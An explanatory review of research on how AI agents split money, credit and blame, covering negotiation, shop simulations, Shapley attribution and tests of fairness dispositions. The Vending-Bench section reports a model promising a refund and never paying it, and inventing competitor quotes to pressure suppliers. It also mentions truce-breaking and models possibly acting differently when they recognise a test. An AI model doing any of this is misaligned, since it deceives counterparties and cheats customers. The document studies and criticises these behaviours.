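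Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to agree to requests. That is plausible, but other causes contributed. The model sold some cubes at a loss because it had quoted prices without looking up the cost, and customers were deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

The instructions also complicate the comparison with the benchmarks. Anthropic told the model that it owned the vending machine and should generate profits, so it was nominally giving away its own money, as in the runs where Llama 3.3 70B offered 92%. The model might have been less generous if the instructions had named a principal who would bear the losses, but nobody tested that.

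The second phase used newer models, better tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that after the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop money. The chief executive rejected more than a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, so the chief executive was a weak check on the shopkeeper.

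By the end, the shop had mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credits much of this to procedures, such as having the shopkeeper look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This resembles Liu's finding that a program blocked unauthorized agreements more reliably than a checklist did. Anthropic still describes the agents as making decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

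### Refunds the shop owed

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the shop called Vending-Bench, where newer models have erred in the opposite direction. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The second version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The only score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

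Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, finished with $8,017 after running a vending machine business, ahead of Gemini 3 at $5,478 and GPT-5.2 at $3,591. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, it agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar but never paid, reasoning that every dollar mattered. It also told suppliers that competitors had quoted lower prices. Inc., citing Andon Labs, reports that these quotes were invented.

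Claude World, an unofficial site that quotes the simulation's logs, adds that the refund was $3.50 and that the model later listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies. The model estimated that this strategy had saved hundreds of dollars over the year. Even a saving of nearly $1,000 would be less than half of the $2,539 by which Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3, so most of its lead came from other things.

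The pattern continued in July 2026 tests in which several models competed. Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, though that figure is hard to judge without the total customers were owed. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with its competitors, compared with two for OpenAI's model. It still finished one round behind GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $7,000 to Sol's $7,400, according to TechFeed.

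The real and simulated shops differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't establish that models have moved from favouring customers to favouring their principals. The real shop's instructions were to generate profits without going bankrupt, while the simulated shop's were to do "whatever it takes" to maximize the final balance. The models may also have known that the simulated customers were not real. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Opus 4.8 declining to fix prices because doing so was "probably against the rules". The company thinks the model was mostly avoiding penalties that might be built into the simulation.

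Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. Li and Shi attribute part of this to a training change described in the model's system card. Anthropic had trained the previous model in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. It removed this training after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty, and the new model was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Anthropic's evidence came from Andon Labs' own tests, so neither account independently confirms the other. The improvement in behaviour didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the next model as a step back towards the earlier ones.

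A developer that trains a model to bargain harder may therefore also make it more willing to lie to suppliers or keep money that belongs to customers. Training improved the bargaining of the 4-billion-parameter model, but its score measured only what the principal gained, so it does not show whether the training also made the model less honest.

### What an agent owes each side

The case for putting the principal first comes from agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that its duty of loyalty requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything that falls within the relationship. If a principal provides $10,000 for a purchase and the agent finds the goods for $9,000, the agent can't keep the difference. Liu also took his five duties from agency law: loyalty, staying within one's authority,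 confidentiality, candour and diligence.

Riedl and Desai caution that a program is not a legal agent. Software, unlike a person, can't be held liable for exceeding its authority. But a legal agent's duties still describe what a user who delegates a purchase might reasonably expect.

An agent's loyalty has limits because its principal can't authorize it to break the law. A shop that agrees to refund an expired product owes the customer that money, so the law would not treat withholding it as loyal. Even Li and Shi's rules, designed to make agents more loyal, require the model to signal firmness without making things up.

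Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. Claude may therefore bargain for a low price but may not invent a competing quote.

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* reports ratings from representative samples in Britain and the United States, 2,658 people in all. Participants rated an even split highest whether a person or a model made it. But the British participants rated 8 of 11 ways of splitting £10 as less appropriate when a model chose them for someone than when a person chose them directly. The gap was widest for the equal split and for giving away £4, at about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

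When the other player could refuse an offer, the American participants found it about as appropriate for a model to reject one on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. People seem to accept a model that holds out for its user but to be less comfortable with one that decides how much the other side gets. The survey paid participants for guessing the most common answer, so it measures what people think others approve of.

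The two views mostly agree about the experiments. Paying close to $100 when the seller would have accepted $60 serves the buyer badly, and it is no closer to an even split than paying close to $60. An unpaid refund breaks a promise to the customer, which loyalty doesn't excuse. The views disagree about what a skilled and honest agent should do when it could get the product for $61. A loyal agent would take that price unless told otherwise, while an agent that followed the norm of equal splits would offer about $80.

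Even a loyal agent might sometimes pay more than $61. Microsoft notes that its score treats every counterparty alike, although pushing too hard can damage a relationship the user values. A firm that needs the same supplier next year may prefer to pay $75 now. The agent can't know this unless the firm tells it. Liu's benchmark suggests letting the agent ask its principal before it commits.

Riedl and Desai point out that the company that supplies an agent can also profit from its choices, so the agent may not serve only the user. If a user wants an item for under $500 and the agent finds it at $425 and $450, a deal between the company and the more expensive seller could lead the agent to choose the $450 one. The user would still pay less than the limit and might never learn of the cheaper offer. People may also fail to notice when an agent bargains badly. Liu cites an Anthropic pilot in which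 agents traded on employees' behalf. The quality of the model affected the prices, but the employees did not notice.

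## How do models share out credit and blame for joint work?

Credit for joint work is harder to count than the dollars a negotiating agent divides. The bonus sheet listed each employee's share of the output, but on many projects nobody could fill in that column. If one agent finds a bug and another writes the fix, the customer gets a working program, but neither contribution is worth much alone. There may also be no outsider to judge the split, because the agent that writes the final report has often done some of the work it describes.

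### Averaging over every order of joining

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the standard way to divide a joint result when contributions interact. It gives each contributor the average value they add across all the orders in which the contributors could have joined. Suppose agent A alone would produce work worth 4, agent B alone would produce work worth 2, and the two together produce work worth 10. A adds 4 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so its share is 6. B adds 2 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its share is 4.

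| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 6 |
| B, then A | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

So A gets 6 and B gets 4. With two contributors, each keeps what they could have produced alone, and they split the extra 4 equally. For n contributors, the share of contributor i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

The sum runs over all n! orders, Pᵢ is the group that joined before i, and v is the value a group would produce.

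*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) uses the Shapley formula to divide a server's energy use among the requests it handles. It lists four conditions that only this formula satisfies in full. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, anyone who never adds value gets nothing, and a contributor's shares of two separate results add up to their share of the two combined.

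These conditions express a particular idea of fairness, and someone could reject one. A might argue that it deserves two thirds of the 10 because it is twice as productive alone. That split breaks only the last condition, which is the hardest of the four to defend when one result affects the value of another.

The formula also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the value that every possible group would have produced. This requires 255 runs for eight contributors and about 4.3 billion for 32.

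### Taking one contributor away

A method that needs less computation credits each contributor with the value lost when that contributor is removed. In the example, removing A lowers the value by 8 and removing B lowers it by 6. The credits add up to 14, although the work is worth only 10.

Crediting each contributor with the drop in score when they are removed gives too little credit when contributors overlap. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes three agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score unchanged, so all three get zero. The Shapley value instead averages the points each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join. The first to join adds all 14 points, and each agent is first in a third of the orders, so each gets 14/3,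 or about 4.67.

Partial overlap causes a milder version of the same problem. In one medical case, the Shapley value gave agent A 3 points and agent B 11, while removing one agent at a time gave A 0 and B 8. These scores would fit B scoring 14 alone and A scoring 6 alone, with B's answer covering everything in A's.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, argue that Shapley credit discourages agents from duplicating work, because a duplicate gets almost no credit. An agent that copied its answer does get none, because it would have had nothing to offer without the original. But an agent that reached the same answer independently takes half the credit the other agent would otherwise have received.

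### Asking a model who did what

Jiang and colleagues tested how well a model can estimate each agent's contribution to joint work, using 50 cases from HealthBench, a set of medical questions with scoring checklists. Three agents handled separate parts of each question. The researchers scored every possible group of agents to get exact Shapley values, then compared those values with the results of three methods that need less computation. One method was to ask Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, to estimate each agent's share directly.

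| Method | Agreement on ranking (Kendall's tau) | Error in points | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score every group (exact Shapley) | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Trace who supplied each item | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |
| Remove one agent at a time | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| Ask the model for shares | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |

A tau of 0.479 means that, ignoring ties, the model ordered about 74% of pairs of agents correctly, compared with half for guessing. Its shares had the same total as the exact ones, so an error of 12.90 means that it gave about 6.5 points per case to the wrong agent. With four agents, the model's estimates were better on both measures than those from removing one agent at a time.

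In the researchers' own tracing method, a model identifies which agents' text supports each checklist item, and the method then calculates the Shapley shares. In one example, agent A picks out a patient's details, B uses them to make a diagnosis and reduce a drug dose, C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the notes, and D writes the prescription. The diagnosis is worth 10 points and needs either C or both A and B. C's contribution therefore completes the diagnosis unless C joins last, so C gets two thirds of the points and A and B split the rest. The prescription is worth 20 points and needs A, B and D, who share them equally. In total, A and B get 8.33 points each, and C and D get 6.67 each.

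Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it answered small questions about who said what than when it estimated shares all at once. A user who wants a fair account of joint work would probably do better to ask for a list of who supplied each part than to ask for shares directly.

The comparison has limits. The researchers capped the model's reasoning at 256 tokens, so a newer model with more room might estimate shares much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored the answers behind the "exact" values. In a check of 206 checklist items, its verdicts differed across three runs on 22% of the items for at least one group of agents, and the researchers left such items out. The agents also worked separately, which makes credit easier to assign than when they build on one another's drafts.

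### Blame for a failure

An agent that caused a failure may not deserve blame for it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws on psychological theories that distinguish between causing an outcome, being responsible for it and deserving blame for it. For example, an agent that caused an error by following a bad instruction may deserve less blame because it did what it was told.

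One of Jiang and colleagues' cases shows how a tracing method can blame the wrong agent. The checklist deducted 9 points if the answer didn't clearly oppose a doubtful treatment. None of the three agents did, so each should have lost 3 points. But the method assigned all 9 to B, which had called the treatment a "last resort", even though A and C hadn't opposed it at all. This can happen because an agent that raises a problem badly leaves more evidence than one that ignores it.

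An agent that does little useful work can still ruin the result. In another of their tests, the last agent only merged and formatted the others' work, so it earned little credit, but the score collapsed when the researchers made it introduce errors. Partly because success and failure differ in this way, Yang, Mallick and colleagues propose a separate rule for each. They would divide credit for a success by Shapley value. After a failure, they would penalize the first error and reward later attempts to repair it. They haven't tested the proposal.

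According to *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026), models explain failure much as people do, blaming circumstances when they acted themselves and blaming whoever acted when they only watched.

Agents that seem to be protecting their own company can instead be misled by their position in a chain of work. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested agents from different companies that passed work along a chain and then had to trace a fault. With three companies, GPT agents found the source 13.4% of the time when their own company had introduced the fault and 44.3% when another had. For Claude agents, the figures were 42.5% and 59.6%. An agent at the point where a fault enters sees it in the material it receives, so it naturally blames whoever came before. Among agents at the same positions in the chain, company boundaries made almost no difference.

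### Two agents and a predator

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison with people. Two players look for food along a line of nine locations. Going further earns more points but brings them closer to a predator, and they lose points if it attacks. Each player privately picks a location, and both end up at the midpoint between their choices, so they share the result. Afterwards, each rates their own share of the credit for a win or the blame for a loss as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

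The researchers ran 800 agents through 60 paired rounds each and compared them with 764 people. All the agents were Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, with instructions that made them cautious, neutral or bold. People claimed 0.081 more credit for wins than blame for losses. The agents showed the same bias, but their gap was only 0.031.

The table gives the average share that players assigned to themselves.

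| Player's choice | People: credit for a win | People: blame for a loss | Agents: credit for a win | Agents: blame for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than the partner's | 0.469 | 0.300 | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| Same as the partner's | 0.524 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Riskier than the partner's | 0.656 | 0.619 | 0.656 | 0.568 |

When the partners chose differently, their shares should add up to 1. People's shares add up to about 1.13 after a win and 0.92 after a loss, so they claimed too much credit and accepted too little blame. The agents' shares add up to 1.09 after a win and 1.00 after a loss, so they overclaimed credit almost as much as people did, but their shares covered all the blame. These sums are rough because they combine averages over different rounds.

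The agents chose the midpoint, meaning equal responsibility, in 74% of rounds. A typical agent used only about two of the five ratings, while people used four. Choosing the midpoint could be a considered judgement that both players were equally responsible, or just the easiest answer.

The table shows that the agents did not always choose the midpoint. After a win, the bolder partner's average rating was 0.656. Since the agents never gave themselves the top rating, the bolder partner must have claimed 0.75 at least three fifths of the time. The midpoint is also often the most accurate rating available. If we divide responsibility by how far each player chose to go, a player who picks location 6 while their partner picks 4 is 60% responsible, and the nearest rating is 0.5. A rating of 0.75 is nearest only when one player goes more than about 1.7 times as far as the other.

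Other features of the test would encourage a default answer. The agents gave a number without written reasoning, and each saw a table of its own earlier ratings, so an agent that began with 0.5 could easily keep repeating it. A researcher could test this by removing the midpoint from the scale or asking for percentages. If agents that had made very different choices still gave the rating closest to an equal split, habit would be the better explanation.

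Even a considered rating may reveal little about how an agent behaves. People who gave more weight to their partner when choosing a location also had a smaller self-serving bias. Among the agents, this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far apart the partners were. The ratings were private and did not affect anyone's score, so the agents lost nothing by being generous, as with gifts in a hypothetical dictator game.

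### When credit rewards the worse choice

An agent can influence its credit through what it builds as well as how it describes it. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove in *It Pays to Brag?* that fair credit rules can reward the wrong choice.

Suppose an agent can finish a program either by writing its own component, for a result worth 10, or by using a colleague's existing component, for a result worth 100 that needs nothing from the agent. Under the Shapley value, the agent gets all 10 in the first case and nothing in the second. An agent that maximizes its credit therefore writes its own component, and the firm ends up with 90 less than it could have had.

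Doron-Arad and Mossel show that this problem extends beyond the Shapley value. They require a rule to hand out all the credit, give nothing to anyone who could not have contributed, and not create extra credit when it combines overlapping contributions. Any such rule must base credit only on how someone actually built the result, ignoring better ways of building it, so it can't guarantee that the most valuable choice earns the most credit.

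A rule that drops the requirement about overlaps can avoid the problem. For example, it could split the credit equally among everyone who could have contributed to some version. The agent then gets 5 for writing its own component or 50 for using the colleague's, so it picks the better one. But this rule ignores how much each person did.

Nobody in the paper's proof exaggerates, despite the title, because everyone knows what each person contributed. The proof therefore implies that honest descriptions aren't enough when agents report their own work. An agent could truthfully report that it wrote a whole component when it would have been better not to write it.

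In practice, contributions are often uncertain too, which gives agents a second way to gain credit. *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) argues that the Shapley value does not suit teams whose members' own judgements are the only evidence of who did what, because nobody can measure objectively what each member added.

These incentives matter most if developers use credit to train agents, as some researchers have begun to do. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares three rules for rewarding one team's work. If every member gets the same reward, a member that made only wrong claims gets as much as the members that found the answer. If each member is rewarded for its own success, two members with the same finding each get full credit for it. Shapley credit splits the credit for that finding between them and penalizes each member for its own wrong claims.

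*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a method in which two agents rate themselves and each other. A check of the final answer determines most of each agent's reward, and the ratings adjust it only slightly, so favorable ratings can't earn an agent a good reward for a wrong answer.

### Credit that depends on the name

A model's judgement of a contribution can change with the name attached to it. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on quotations from people of different races and genders, matching the groups for fame by the number of Google results for each name. When asked directly for the author, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly named White men about 10 percentage points more often than any other group.

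The researchers also asked the models only to summarize the context of each quotation, which left each model to decide whether the author was worth mentioning. GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47% of the quotations by White men and 64% of those by Black women. When the researchers supplied the author's name, GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author for 3.6% and 3.9%, respectively. Even with the name supplied, the gap remained in some other models. Llama 4 Maverick left out the right author for 15% of quotations by White men and 26% of those by Black women.

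An agent writing up a project would usually have its colleagues' names in the files, so the result with names supplied is more relevant here. It suggests that the strongest models might show little of this bias in joint work, although quoting an author is a different task from crediting a colleague.

Labels also affect how models judge one another's work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models gave identical selections an average score of about 4.9 when the selections were labeled as their own and 4.5 when they were labeled as another model's. The true source had no significant effect. However, *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that the direction of the bias can vary. Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model, while Gemini scored a text about economic competition 0.28 lower.

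The blame models assign also depends on identity. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) had four models judge accounts of personal disputes. Changing the other person to a woman raised the odds that a model blamed the narrator by a factor of 2.7 to 9.2.

### Declaring the AI's share

When people and AI systems work together, a statement of what the AI did can affect how others judge the work. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and changed only the section on AI use. Six AI reviewers then rated the versions from 0 to 10.

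Declaring AI help with writing, code or research did not change ratings significantly, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. Three of the six reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and the authors had reviewed each step. The drop was 0.48 points for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 when they gave a rating without writing a review. All six gave lower ratings, by 0.22 to 4.12 points, when the statement said that AI had done everything. Of the statements declaring AI use, only that one didn't say the authors took responsibility for the content, which may explain part of the drop.

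Small drops in score can lead to rejection when a paper is near the cutoff. In a simulation where a single AI reviewer accepted the best 27.4% of papers, declaring the agent's role made the three stricter reviewers reject more of the papers they would otherwise have accepted. The rejection rate for those papers rose by 8 to 18 percentage points more than it did when the review was simply repeated.

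The reviewers were rating the paper, and its contents hadn't changed, though a reader might reasonably give the human authors less credit for experiments that an agent ran. If reviewers treat credit and quality as the same thing, authors have a reason to understate what the AI did.

Software projects keep a more detailed record, but the record depends heavily on settings. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), coding agents often write the message that accompanies a commit (a saved change), and some list themselves as co-author beneath the user's name. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which people and agents translated a proof into a computer-checkable form. Of the project's 2,778 commits, 788 (28.4%) name an agent. Agents' true share is higher, because early agent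 sessions saved their work under the accounts of the people who ran them.

Authorship involves responsibility as well as credit. An AI system drafted *Artificial Organisations* (2026), a paper about the system itself, under human direction over about 500 writing projects. The people remained the authors, on the grounds that only people can answer for whether the paper is correct and credits others properly.

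There seems to be no published experiment in which agents finish a joint job, write it up and decide whom to credit. One would be fairly easy to build from the methods above. Three agents could complete a project with tools, and one of them could then write the contribution statement. The researcher would rerun the project with every smaller group of agents to estimate Shapley values, and compare them with the statement. Having each agent write the statement in turn would show whether agents give themselves more credit when they are the writer. Giving the project log to an agent that did none of the work would show how much of any error comes from self-promotion and how much from difficulty in judging who did what.

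## What can realistic tasks show about a model's dispositions that games cannot?

Realistic tasks can reveal things about a model's dispositions that labelled games can't, but their results are harder to interpret. A disposition is a tendency that persists across wordings, roles and tasks. An agent that claims too much credit in one project report may have such a tendency, or it may have misread a single log. Its claim helps us predict the next report only if it came from a disposition.

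### What a job can reveal

A labelled game makes it clear that there is something to share, so it can't show whether a model would notice a fairness question by itself. The bonus task can, because its log records whether the assistant opens the timesheet and the output report, or asks the manager which rule to use. Either step shows that the assistant treated the split as a choice that needs a reason.

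A realistic task also shows what a model will give up for fairness when its instructions conflict with it. The dictator game has no employer whose interests could conflict with an even split. In Fish and colleagues' roster task, equal pay cost the firm about 30% of its revenue, and most models accepted that loss. In Vending-Bench, paying a $3.50 refund would have reduced the shop's final balance, and Claude Opus 4.6 kept the money.

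Many jobs also last long enough for a model's actions to drift from its first answer. The mayors in the town simulation made about a hundred assignments each, and the inequality built up gradually. In Anthropic's real shop, Claude announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days, a reversal that a single question about discounts would have missed.

### What a job hides

In a dictator game, a $30 gift costs the giver and brings the other player exactly $30. The bonus sheet doesn't specify payoffs this way. The researcher doesn't know whether Carla will leave if she gets less than $6,000, or how much the manager would mind. An assistant that pays by output may be trying to keep her at the firm, rewarding merit, or both.

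People also disagree about what the staff deserve. A researcher who measures only the distance from equal total pay would give a lower score to an assistant that paid Carla, Dan and Elif the same hourly rate.

Finally, a task may have no single point at which the model chooses a split. The split can result from dozens of actions and from things the model failed to do. In the shared dinner orders, for instance, the agent that paid had often not yet read the message with a colleague's wishes.

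A researcher can restore some of this clarity by stating the payoffs, but then the job starts to resemble a game again. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, adding numbers to the stories made several models less cooperative.

### Seven other explanations for an equal split

If the assistant files $4,000 for each employee, a researcher might read this as a leaning towards equality. The table lists seven other explanations, each with an extra run that would help to distinguish it from that leaning. The coordination row applies when each employee has their own agent and the three agents have to agree on a sheet.

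| Other explanation | Extra run | Result that supports it | Result that supports a leaning towards equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled norm: the model repeats the usual answer | Elif has already received $3,000 of the same bonus as an advance | $4,000 each again | $5,000, $5,000 and $2,000 |
| Duty to the role: the model files what it thinks the manager wants | Managers with different tastes all leave the choice to the assistant | Each manager gets the split she would like | Equal pay for every manager |
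| Wording | The same request as a paragraph, a list and a form | The split changes with the format | Equal pay in every format |
| Lack of skill | An instruction to pay strictly by output | The assistant can't produce the right sheet | It can, but it pays equally when left to choose |
| Failed coordination | One assistant acts for all three employees | Only the group of agents pays equally | The single assistant does too |
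| Noise | Thirty runs with different teams and figures | The rule varies from run to run | Equal pay in nearly every run |
| Recognition of a test | Some versions look like a test and others look as real as possible | Equal pay only in versions that look like a test | Equal pay in both |

Because of the advance in the first row, the familiar answer no longer gives equal pay. The whole bonus is now $15,000, so equal pay means $5,000 each, and Elif should get only $2,000 more. A model that has merely learned to divide the pot by the number of people would still enter $4,000 three times.

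Another way to rule out recalled answers is to use games that no model has seen. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, built a family of 883,320 new strategic games to test how well GPT-4o could predict people's choices when given different personas. Some arbitrary personas, such as historical figures, matched people's choices in one game and failed in its variants. In their example, a model told to offer between $6 and $9 can match people perfectly in a $20 dictator game, but the instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to divide. Similarly, "prefers equality" may describe a model's choices in one task by accident.

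Following a norm can itself reflect a disposition. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* uses a theory in which departing from an equal split causes psychological discomfort, which grows with the size of the departure and with the person's general readiness to follow rules. On this theory, someone who gives half because it is the norm has a disposition to follow rules. We could say the same of a model if the norm guided it in unfamiliar tasks. If the model stops splitting evenly as soon as the familiar wording is gone, it is better described as recalling an answer.

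The same goes for duty to the role. An assistant that gives each manager the split she would like may have a very stable disposition to please managers. A firm would learn a lot from this about how the assistant behaves, but little about what it considers fair.

### How steady the roster scores are

Of the 16 models Fish and colleagues tested, 15 had a competence score of at least 0.90 on the roster, so lack of skill explains little of the leaning towards equal pay. The researchers also measured noise with a reliability score, which is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's scores across runs, so a model that always makes the same trade-off gets 1.

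| Model | Average score (0 = equal pay, 1 = greatest revenue) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.89 |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 chose equal pay almost every time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview fairly consistently favoured revenue while giving some weight to equality. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 tended to pick extremes, and every run of Claude Opus 4.1 scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. A firm that used Claude Opus 4.1 would usually get something close to equal pay and occasionally get the opposite, so its average score of 0.19 would be a poor forecast for any one month. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are both highly competent, so they may treat both extremes as defensible and settle on one early in each run.

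### Equal pay and political slant

A model's steady score on one roster may still predict nothing about its behaviour elsewhere. Fish and colleagues compared their results with ModelSlant, a 2025 study in which Americans rated the political slant of models' answers. The raters perceived all the models as leaning towards the Democratic Party, some more than others. When Fish and colleagues grouped the models by company, the companies whose models preferred equal pay also had the stronger perceived slant. Google's models favoured revenue most, followed by Anthropic's, while OpenAI's older models and Grok strongly preferred equal pay.

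Fish and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. The comparison covers four companies, so it has only four data points. It includes only models released before May 6, 2025, which leaves Anthropic with one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.16. Google's three models range from 0.03 to 0.33, so they differ more from one another than the companies' averages do.

Google's place in the order also depends on its weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. That model scored 0.33, but its competence score was only 0.71, so it may have favoured revenue partly by mistake. Without it, the other two Google models average 0.13, below Anthropic's 0.16, and the two companies change places.

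A second comparison uses only OpenAI models. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its GPT-5 models showed less liberal bias than their predecessors. On the roster, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored 0.23 and 0.21, while three older OpenAI models scored between 0.00 and 0.07. Differences between companies can't explain this gap, but much else changed between those generations. Neither comparison involves another division of money. A better test would check whether the models that equalized pay on the roster also did so on a different payroll task.

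### Separating values from mistakes

A model that contributes little to a shared fund may care little about others, or it may have planned badly. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate both possibilities at once from the same choices. They assume that a model values an outcome, apart from a constant scale, at

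U = m·[(1 − a)·X + a·Y] − e·|X − Y| + v·E

X is the model's own money, Y is its partner's, and E is an effect on the environment. The weights m, e and v set how much money, equality and the environment matter. The altruism parameter a runs from 0, where only the model's own money counts, to 1, where only the partner's does. At 0.5, the model values a dollar equally whoever gets it.

Suppose each token that a model puts into a fund returns 0.6 tokens to each of two players. Contributing a token then costs the model 0.4 tokens and gives its partner 0.6. If only money matters, and the model puts weight a on its partner's payoff and 1 − a on its own, contributing is worthwhile when 0.6a > 0.4(1 − a), or a > 0.4. A model with a = 0.5 should contribute everything, and one with a = 0 should contribute nothing.

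Real choices are less tidy, so the method also estimates how closely a model follows its own values. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing option i out of n is

P(i) = (1 − ε)·exp(βqᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βqⱼ) + ε/n

Here qᵢ is the value of option i, β measures how reliably the model picks options with higher values, and ε is the share of choices it makes at random. The full version also allows for short-sighted planning, discounting of later rounds and a tendency to repeat the previous move. If β is 0, a model that can contribute between 0 and 10 tokens will average 5 however altruistic it is, so one average can't identify a model's values. Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios per game with different returns, partners and lengths, because a careless altruist and a careless egoist respond differently when the returns change.

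One study tested three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in three games about shared funds and resources and on 15 standard-style instruments for measuring preferences, ten established and five new. Without a persona, all three models had an altruism of about 0.5 in the instruments and close to 0 in every game. The weight on equality was near zero in both settings. Where these models gave weight to others' payoffs, they seem to have favored a higher total over a smaller gap, much like the 2024 models that divided objects to reach a high total but left some recipients envying others.

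The mismatch showed up in actual play when Abels and colleagues used the instruments to predict the last round of each game. The models earned more for themselves than predicted in all nine combinations of model and game. Bad planning can't explain this, because there are no later rounds to plan for.

However, behavior in one game did predict behavior in another. The team estimated values and error rates from one game and applied them to another without adjustment. These estimates generally predicted choices at least as accurately as a perfect planner that was given the values in the model's persona instructions. So the models behaved consistently across games that involved a partner, but the one-off instruments did not detect this.

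The effect of instructions about values also varied between games. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an estimated weight of 0.99 in one game, 0.88 in another and 0.42 in the third.

The method has limits that matter for realistic tasks. Abels and colleagues used one wording for each game and told the models exactly how the scripted partner would behave. They also caution that estimating values and errors together may not separate the two uniquely. To apply the method to the bonus sheet, a researcher would have to put numbers on what the manager and each employee gain, which jobs usually don't specify.

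### Features inside a model

Researchers can also look for a tendency to share inside the model instead of inferring it from choices. Zhang and colleagues found internal features of Llama 3.1 8B that differed between a generous and a selfish persona in the dictator game. They kept 2,048 features, or 0.024% of the total, that differed in the same direction across the original pair of prompts and eight variations in wording and amount.

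To test whether the features affect giving, they kept the generous prompt but replaced the activity of some features with the values recorded under the selfish one. Replacing 328 features that are mostly active in multi-step reasoning tasks cut average giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two personas. Replacing 327 features associated with quick judgements cut it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of similar size cut it by 0.6 points.

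The effect did extend to other prompts. When the team pushed the model in the generous direction during a trust game, in which an investor sends money that is tripled and may get some back, the average investment rose from 16.4% of the money to 43.2%. Pushing the other way cut it to 2.8%. Answers to three number puzzles hardly changed, so the intervention didn't simply make the model write larger numbers.

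But it is uncertain what the features represent. Sending money in a trust game can be profitable, so a bigger investment may reflect optimism or willingness to take risks. Some of the features promote words such as "split" and "50", and others promote "zero" and "lowest", so pushing on them may have acted on the idea of an even split rather than concern for the other player. Every prompt was short and asked for a single whole number.

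The bonus task could help separate generosity from a habit of splitting evenly. The assistant owns none of the $12,000, so it can't be generous with its own money. If the same push moved the entries towards $4,000 each, the features would have more to do with even splits than with giving. An 8-billion-parameter model might have trouble using the folder and the tools, but a researcher could start with the short story version of the task.

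### When the model suspects a test

A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so it is hard to rule out that it has done so. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognizing a test, writing that one has recognized it, and acting on that recognition. Most checks, including the one in *GT-HARMBENCH*, detect only what the model writes.

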